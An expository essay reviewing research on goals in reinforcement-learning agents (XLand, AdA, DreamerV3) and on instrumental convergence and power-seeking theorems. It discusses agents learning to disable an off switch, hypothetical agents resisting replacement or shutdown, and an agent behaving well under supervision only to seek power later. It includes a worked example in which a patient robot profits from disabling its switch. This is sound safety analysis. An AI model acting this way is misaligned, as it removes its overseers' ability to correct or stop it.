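In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents in XLand, a DeepMind system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere, standing near a black pyramid or not being seen by an opponent. The agent receives the goal as an input at every step and gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it meets the goal, in episodes of up to 900 steps (two minutes). It can't observe the reward, so it has to work out whether it has met the goal.

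Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything, so a program keeps a proposed task only if random play does badly on it and the agent reliably beats random play but seldom scores highly. Training ran for five generations, and each new agent learned partly from the previous generation's best agent. The first two generations earned reward for meeting a goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. This got them to explore, whereas an agent that disturbs something under the ordinary reward risks losing reward it can't see.

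The final agent earned some reward on every new test task that a person could have solved. In one world, its target was on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that it may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving objects around when it was stuck. The agent was assigned its goal in either case, so the uncertainty is only about whether it planned how to reach it.

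One of their tests comes close to measuring whether the agent has a lasting aim. In 500 tasks with simple goals, the researchers gave the agent one goal for the first minute and a different one for the next two minutes. During training, goals had never changed partway through an episode. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the second goal as it did when the researchers wiped its memory at the switch.

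If pursuing the first goal had left the agent attached to it, we would expect a lower score. The agent seems to take its goal from its input, much like the system Christiano described. But the score measures only the second goal, so it wouldn't show what the agent did about the first goal when it wasn't working on the second. The agent is also much less likely to become attached to a goal in a minute than over the whole of training.

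Stooke and colleagues also checked the agent's value estimates for consistency. The goal "A or B" can't be worth less than A alone, since the agent could just do A. The estimates satisfied this rule about 90 per cent of the time on goals with two or three options, even though training included an extra term that encouraged it. So its estimates contradicted one another fairly often, even within a single task.

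### Working out hidden rules

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand with rules that the agent may have to discover. For example, a yellow sphere might vanish when it comes near a black cube, leaving a purple cube. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the resulting agent, AdA. AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion and had up to six tries at each. The world reset between tries, but AdA kept its memory.

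The researchers then stopped changing AdA's weights and gave it 1,000 new tasks. On over 80 per cent of them, it improved with more tries. On 30 further hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. It would try one pair of objects, reach a dead end, try another pair on the next attempt, and then repeat the successful combination more efficiently. It failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

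AdA clearly adapts its means to an assigned goal. It is less clear whether it pursues the stated goal or the reward, because it receives both the goal and its last reward as inputs. The network that learned to switch levers also took reward as an input. In AdA's training, reward arrived exactly when the goal was met, so an agent that tried to increase its reward would have done just as well as one that pursued the goal. Researchers could test which one AdA pursues by stating one goal and rewarding another.

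### What the diamond reward specified

Minecraft is a video game set in an endless, randomly generated world, where players dig up materials and make tools from them. Diamonds lie deep underground, and experienced players need about 20 minutes to get one. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first agent to find diamonds there from scratch without human data or a designed sequence of lessons. DreamerV3 learns a model of the world and trains its policy on imagined futures of about 15 steps, using a value function to estimate the reward that comes after them.

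The diamond was only the last of 12 items that each earned the agent a reward of 1 once per episode, so finding diamonds does not necessarily show that the agent set out to find them. The other items were a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot and an iron pickaxe. The reward also rose or fell by 0.01 for each heart of health the agent gained or lost. All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end only 0.4 per cent of episodes produced one.

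The discount factor was 0.997, and the game runs at 20 steps per second. A reward one minute away therefore has a weight of 0.997¹²⁰⁰, or less than 3 per cent. For a diamond 20 minutes away, the weight is 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³². At the start of an episode, the diamond has almost no effect on which actions training favours, and nearly all of the effect comes from the rewards for nearer items.

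The wooden pickaxe was a means to the diamond, but the designers also rewarded the agent separately for making one. The agent may have learned a chain of short-term aims, each of which happens to lead to the next. In Turner's story, the diamond shard grows strongest because every task ends at a diamond. By the same reasoning, DreamerV3 should develop a stronger shard for wood than for diamonds, since an episode can't reach a diamond without wood and most episodes never reach a diamond.

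A second diamond in the same episode earns nothing. It would be worth testing whether a trained agent keeps mining after the first and replaces a broken pickaxe. A later agent, Dreamer 4, is less useful for this question. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it learned to obtain diamonds entirely from existing recordings, so it did not have to discover how by acting.

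### A goal without a reward

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent no reward at all. In one task, a simulated robot arm received a single observation of the desired result, a green block in the left-hand bin. Before it ever put the block in the bin, it learned to move its hand, then to push the block, then to grip and lift it. Once it could put the block there reliably, it explored less. The researchers said they had no clear theoretical explanation for why this worked so well.

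Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer one. The method learns to represent each state as a list of numbers, ψ(s), and trains these lists to predict which states tend to follow which. Under an assumption about how well the training works, they prove that the agent maximizes the discounted sum of

ψ(s) · ψ(g)

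where g is the supplied goal. The product is high when a state's representation resembles the goal's. It acts as a reward, though nobody wrote it as one.

At first, every state looks much like the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training makes those places look less like it, so the agent moves on. Suppose the agent chooses between two doors, each with a similarity of 0.8. It is equally likely to pick either. After several fruitless visits, the similarity for the left-hand door falls to 0.2. The odds of choosing the right-hand door are then exp(0.6/τ) to 1, where τ sets how random the choice is. If τ is 0.2, the agent now goes right 95 per cent of the time. When it finally reaches the goal, the states along the successful route start to look more like the goal, and the agent follows that route again.

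Bastankhah and colleagues got the same seemingly curious behavior in a small puzzle where the agent had no neural network, only a stored list of numbers for each state. They also gave the agent an imaginary goal that matched no state in a world of four rooms. It searched one room after another, and each in turn stopped resembling the goal. The agent persisted without success, but the goal was still supplied as an input, so this persistence doesn't amount to a lasting aim.

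Further tests showed that the agent pursues whatever its network represents as similar to the goal. When the researchers moved its starting point close to the real goal during training, it headed for the nearest area that looked like the goal, even when the path to the goal itself was shorter. When they gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal, the agent visited the patch far more often, and made detours to it even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and took another route.

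The designers supplied the goal in these experiments, and a series of subgoals emerged. The results also show that an agent can search flexibly for the wrong thing. This would be hard to detect from its success rate, because the detours often ended at the right place.

### Does variety produce a planner or a drive?

Training on many tasks could discourage lasting goals. In XLand, one game may require the agent to hold the purple sphere and another to keep away from it. An agent with a fixed preference for purple spheres would do badly in the second game, so training should weaken that preference and favour a general planner that takes its goal as an input. The goal-switch result is consistent with this explanation.

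But variety doesn't weaken a drive that is useful in nearly every task. Suppose the litter robot trains on 100 different jobs. Charging its battery first earns 1 extra point in 95 of them and loses 1 point in the other five. A robot that always charges first gains an average of 0.90 points per job, while one that works out when to charge first gains 0.95. The difference is small, so training may leave the robot with a drive to charge, just as it left agents in mazes going to the corner where the cheese usually was. More variety would weaken that drive only if it included more jobs where charging first lost points.

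Stooke and colleagues report some tendencies of this kind. Their agent sought out another player to see what it was doing, whatever that player's goal was. It also used its tagging gadget to remove a player who was holding an object it needed, whether or not the player meant to interfere. In one game, the agent could use either of two spheres, and another player wanted one of them. As training went on, the agent increasingly took the one the other player didn't want, though this did not necessarily raise its average reward. Avoiding conflict had probably increased its reward in other games. These may be simple habits, since the tests didn't measure whether the agent would find new ways to avoid a conflict.

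Another result is evidence against this agent having a general drive to keep its options open. In a test world with a chasm that nobody could climb out of, the agent fell in. Its training worlds never contained such traps, so being careless about them had never reduced its reward. Every episode also ended within two minutes, and nothing carried over to the next. For the long-lived agents that Silver and Sutton propose, running out of a resource could do lasting damage, so training would give them much more reason to develop a drive to keep their options open.

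Designers could also build the drive in. Researchers have a measure called empowerment for how much an agent's actions can affect its future. It is the largest amount of information that the choice of actions can carry about the state that results:

empowerment(s) = max I(s′; actions | s)

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot in a shed that can reach 4 places has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot in the yard that can reach 32 has 5. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, connect this measure to instrumental convergence, because having options helps with many goals. They worry that maximizing empowerment would tie an agent too closely to its present surroundings, and propose that agents should instead maximize control over their own stored knowledge. An agent trained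 either way would seek options because its designers trained it to, so its behaviour would not be evidence that such a drive emerges by itself.

### Taking away the incentive

A better experiment would stop rewarding something the agent used to pursue, then block the usual way of getting it. Switching off the reward isn't enough. If the weights are frozen and the agent can't observe its reward, as in XLand, it will act as before whatever its goals are. If learning continues under a method like PPO, a sudden loss of reward first weakens whatever the agent is doing. Once its value function predicts no reward, the updates cancel out on average, and old behaviour may persist only because training no longer discourages it.

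Researchers could instead give the agent a goal that is already met and will stay met. For example, they could train agents on thousands of tasks in which batteries are nearly always useful, then freeze the weights and ask one agent to stand on an orange floor in a world where every floor is orange. The agent earns full reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to collect batteries unless it has come to value them. The researchers could then put the batteries behind a kind of barrier that the agent can get past but has never had to cross to reach a battery.

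| Test | Planner that follows its input | Lasting drive for batteries | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is already met | No special interest in batteries | Collects them | May collect them |
| The goal is already met and a new barrier blocks the batteries | Ignores them | Finds a way past | Goes to the usual place or gets stuck |
| The goal requires leaving batteries alone | Leaves them | Is torn, or takes some | May take some |

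The middle row matters most, since a habit could explain the other results. The researchers would also need a second group of agents that had learned the same skills in worlds where batteries were useless. If those agents got past the barrier just as often, they might be exploring. If only the first group did so, the researchers would still have to repeat the test in worlds that looked quite different, because a drive for batteries might be active only in places like those where batteries had been useful.

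## Would such agents seek power?

People worry about agents that try to control money, computers or their own off switches. In 2008, Omohundro argued that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this thesis, called instrumental convergence, its best-known form in 2012.

Carlsmith's version of the argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assumes that agents plan and that power would help them carry out their plans. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun have suggested that this worry comes from projecting human instincts onto machines, but Carlsmith's version doesn't assume that machines have human-like ambition.

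### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, the litter robot might come to a fork where one path leads to a shed, where it switches off for good, and the other leads through a gate to the yard, the orchard and the street, any of which it can settle in. Assume that each of these four final places has a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, and that there is no discounting, so only the final place matters. Each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the gate is the better choice for three quarters of reward functions. Discounting can change this fraction. If γ is 0, the robot compares only the shed and the gateway itself, and each has the higher reward half the time.

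Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k places has an average reward of k/(k + 1). The shed therefore has a power of about 0.5 and the gateway about 0.75 when γ is close to 1.

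The theorems don't require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward beyond the gate. The general results count rearrangements in the same way. Being switched off is usually a single state with no way out, so for most rearrangements of a reward function, the best policy avoids it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

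However, an option that gives an agent less power can still be the better choice for most reward functions. Suppose an agent can reach three final places by going north, while going north-east leads more directly to two of them but cuts off the third. Going north gives the agent more power (0.75 versus 0.67), but going north-east is the best first move for two thirds of reward functions.

The proofs apply to the best possible policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers don't pick rewards at random. If they want the robot to park in the shed after work, they will give the shed a high reward, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements would send it elsewhere. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek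 power. They conjecture that the best policies would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

### From best policies to trained agents

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent acts perfectly. In their simplified Pac-Man example, the player dies, reaches a cherry or reaches an apple. The decision-maker has adjustable settings, such as how much it values each outcome. It is retargetable from death to fruit if swapping some of the values always turns a setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit. Only two of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes favour death. In general, if each setting that leads to death has n such swaps, all with different results, then at least n times as many settings lead to fruit as to death.

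When Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to training, the setting is the reward function and the outcome is what the trained agent does. A collection of contextual heuristics can meet the theorem's condition without being a coherent goal-maximizer, as long as a different reward would have produced heuristics that led to a different outcome. But the theorem is so broad partly because its criterion for power-seeking is weak. One of their examples is a decision-maker that ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. It gets fruit two times in three, though it has no tendency to protect itself.

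Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for the effects of training by counting only goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. Suppose the litter robot trained in one yard and is now in a warehouse. It can switch itself off, or drive to one of three loading bays and stay there. Training never included the warehouse, so it doesn't limit how much the robot values each bay or being off. For every goal that favours switching off, we can swap the value of being off with the value of a bay. The new goal fits the training equally well and favours staying on. There are three such swaps, so at least three quarters of the compatible goals favour staying on. With n places the robot could keep returning to, the share is at least n/(n + 1) if the discount factor is high enough.

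Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with the training rewards. They also assume that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training, and that no state has a negative reward. The last assumption matters because a robot that lost a point at every step would do better by switching off.

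Random selection is the hardest assumption to accept. Brown and Young's agents, which learned to find coloured shapes, valued a new object according to the features it shared with objects they had trained on. Similarly, a robot that always earned a reward for parking in its dock might head for anything in the warehouse that resembles a dock. Training could therefore make the robot either more or less likely to accept shutdown than we would expect from the count.

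Turner has since warned against relying on his theorems. He says the 2019 paper strongly makes a mistake he later criticized, assuming that a trained agent aims at reward, and he now thinks that focusing on optimal policies is misleading. Much earlier, someone had told him that the optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons that was best for reproductive fitness. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, so it doesn't help predict what real people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but has since called this a serious error that made his work much less useful. He thinks better of the retargetability paper, whose theorems he considers still informative about agents that make decisions based on how much each option will bring of something they care about, such as diamonds.

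### Useful or wanted?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power may be useful for most goals, that agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without trying to wipe out every competitor.

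Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose the designers fit the shed with twelve stalls, where the robot can only count sheep and can never leave. The shed now has twelve final places, compared with three beyond the gate, so by the earlier count, entering the shed is best for 80 per cent of reward functions. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers can easily make agents harmless by adding such stalls. If they don't, because a sensible agent would treat all the stalls alike, then the fact that being switched off is a single state doesn't tell us much about behaviour either. The objection seems right for agents that recognize similar situations, which good learning methods encourage.

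He is less convincing about agents trained from scratch. He argues that advanced AI will understand morality well enough to avoid the worst mistakes, and gives the example of GPT-4o, which refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But GPT-4o had learned from human text, whereas an agent trained from scratch would have to get any such scruples from its reward, or from the people and other agents it met in training.

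In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that rational choice still has some biases, including towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's present desires, and keeping options open. But the bias towards keeping options open isn't enough to show that the agent would disempower humanity. As Thorstad reports, Gallow points out that disempowering humanity could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

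*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but that it may not predict much. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. Whether the litter robot should choose a bigger battery or a longer arm, for example, depends on its job. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may therefore be of little use for predicting what the first agents trained from scratch will do, and more useful for much stronger ones.

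### Planning for a long-term goal

An agent might seek power because it plans for a long-term goal, because it has come to value something that was once only a means, or because training reinforced a reflex. The theorems don't distinguish between these three causes, but the causes lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

A planner can seek kinds of power that its training never rewarded. If the litter robot wants clean yards for the next ten years and understands that its owner plans to replace it next week, it has a reason to interfere. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training could strengthen such an agent's goal. While the agent expects supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, it behaves well to protect its goal. It then gets a high reward, which reinforces the goal that led it to behave well. After training, it could seek power more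 openly.

This requires the agent to know that it has supervisors and that they can change it. Language models can learn about training from human text. An agent trained only in a simulated world would have to infer this from its observations, and in many simulators no observation would reveal it. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would have better evidence, because they would interact for years with people who corrected their rewards.

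### A means that becomes an end

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show how a small mistake in the reward can make an agent hold on to a means to an end. The litter robot can illustrate their three-state example. The robot searches for the key to a depot and has a 1 in 98 chance of finding it at each step. Holding the key gives a reward of −1 per step. At the next step, the robot can open the depot for a reward of 100, after which it must search for a key again. A full cycle takes 100 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or 0.99 per step.

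Holding the key has a low reward but a high value, because it leads to the depot. Suppose the designers confuse the two slightly, so that the reward they give the robot is

0.95 × true reward + 0.05 × value

The table gives each value relative to searching.

| State | True reward | Value | Reward the robot gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the key | −1 | 97.0 | 3.9 |
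| Opening the depot | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The robot now gets about 1.04 per step if it keeps opening depots and 3.9 per step if it holds on to the first key forever, so the best policy is never to open the depot. Under the true reward, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any confusion, however slight, has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the key is hard enough to find.

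Designers often make this mistake on purpose, because rewarding progress speeds up learning. It can also happen when they infer a reward from people's choices, since people choose partly by what they expect to happen later. Marklund and colleagues show that if people always compare single steps in this way, a standard reward-learning method assigns each state its value plus a constant, instead of its reward. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, a neural network turns users' wishes into rewards, and it could have the same problem if users give good feedback for signs of progress.

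Marklund and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge for a reward learned from human feedback. To finish the level, the agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder instead of continuing to the key.

Confusing means and ends could also keep an agent running. If people want it to shut down and the learned reward gives it credit for each step towards doing so, it may repeat those steps indefinitely instead of shutting down, which would end the rewards. The agent would then be avoiding shutdown without pursuing any further goal.

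In these cases, the reward function is wrong, and the agent only maximizes what it was given. An agent might also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the agent that collected useless keys may have done. If money or computing power had helped in nearly every training task, an agent might come to value them for their own sake, even without a long-term plan for using them or a consistent set of goals. But it would be most likely to seek resources that resembled those in its training, whereas an agent that planned could think of new ones.

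### A reflex at the off switch

One of the gridworlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives an agent a chance to disable its off switch. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 at every step. On the way, it has to cross a square that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for the rest of the run. A button disables this mechanism. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but the reward doesn't reflect this. Pressing it takes a few extra steps and raises the chance of reaching the goal from 50 to 100 per cent, which adds 25 to the expected reward even before counting the steps wasted after an interruption. The agents that Leike and colleagues trained from scratch learned to press the button.

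The result shows that reward training can teach an agent to avoid interruption when nobody intended it to, but not that the agents understood what the button did. They met the same small grid repeatedly, and pressing the button led to more reward, so learning a route that happened to include the button would be enough to explain their behavior. Thornley's gridworld agents learned to lengthen their runs using only a table of action probabilities.

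After training, researchers could replace the button with an unfamiliar way to disable the mechanism, which would help distinguish a planner from an agent with only a reflex. But even a reflex could cause trouble if the real off switch worked much like the one in training.

These agents were not first trained to imitate humans, so they had neither a human habit of leaving safety equipment alone nor a human fear of death. They learned to avoid interruption only because it reduced their reward, and a different reward could have taught them to accept it.

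### Ambition in stories

A benchmark called MACHIAVELLI allows a rough comparison between reward-trained agents and language models. Pan, Chan and colleagues (2023) built it from 134 interactive stories in which the player chooses what the main character does. They used GPT-4 to label scenes for deception, harm to others and gains in several kinds of power, including money and social influence. An agent they trained to score points did better than a random player, but it also caused more harm and gained somewhat more power. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally behaved better than the reward-trained agent, especially when instructed to act morally, though they scored fewer points.

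This is weak evidence that an imitation prior restrains an agent, because the language models differed from the reward-trained agent in many ways besides having imitated people. They had also been trained to be helpful and harmless, and some had explicit moral instructions. A better test would be to train the same kind of network on the same points twice, once from random weights and once after it had learned to predict human text.

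The reward-trained agent's behaviour also reflects what earns points in the stories. Many of them are about ambitious characters, so lying or taking control can earn points. The agent could choose only from options that human authors had written, so it couldn't invent its own ways of gaining power. And because it learned by playing these stories, its choices don't show whether it would seek power in a story where power earned nothing.

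### What sort of goal leads to power?

Whether a planner has reason to seek power depends partly on the scope of its goal. A robot that cares only about clearing a yard of litter today has some reason to prevent people from switching it off before it finishes. It needs control over its switch only until evening, and controlling the city's electricity would hardly help. A pure maximizer with the same goal might still want more power to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, if getting that power carried little risk. An agent that wanted as many clean yards as possible everywhere would have far more use for power.

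The agent's time horizon matters because an agent usually has to give up some reward before it gains power. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 per step while it works, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that someone switches it off permanently. It can disable the switch, but this takes 100 steps in which it earns nothing and someone might still switch it off. The table shows the robot's expected total reward at two discount rates.

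| Discount factor | Keep working | Disable the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91 | 33 |
| 0.9999 | 909 | 8,958 |

The more patient robot gains nearly ten times as much by disabling the switch, while the less patient one ends up worse off. The discount factor here is part of the robot's learned goal, not of its training.

A long plan also requires a fairly stable goal. The XLand agent switched to a new goal within minutes when its input changed, so it would have had little reason to gather resources for the old one. Some people expect capable agents to protect their goals from change, because an agent that drops a goal is less likely to achieve it. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes supports this to some extent. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher, argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational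 without preserving its goals. If that is right, we can't infer stable goals from rationality alone and would need evidence that training produces them.

Other preferences or the risk of failure may still keep an agent with a broad, long-term and stable goal from seeking power. An agent that has come to value resources for their own sake doesn't need such a goal to seek power. It could take whatever money or computing power it came across without any plan for using it later.
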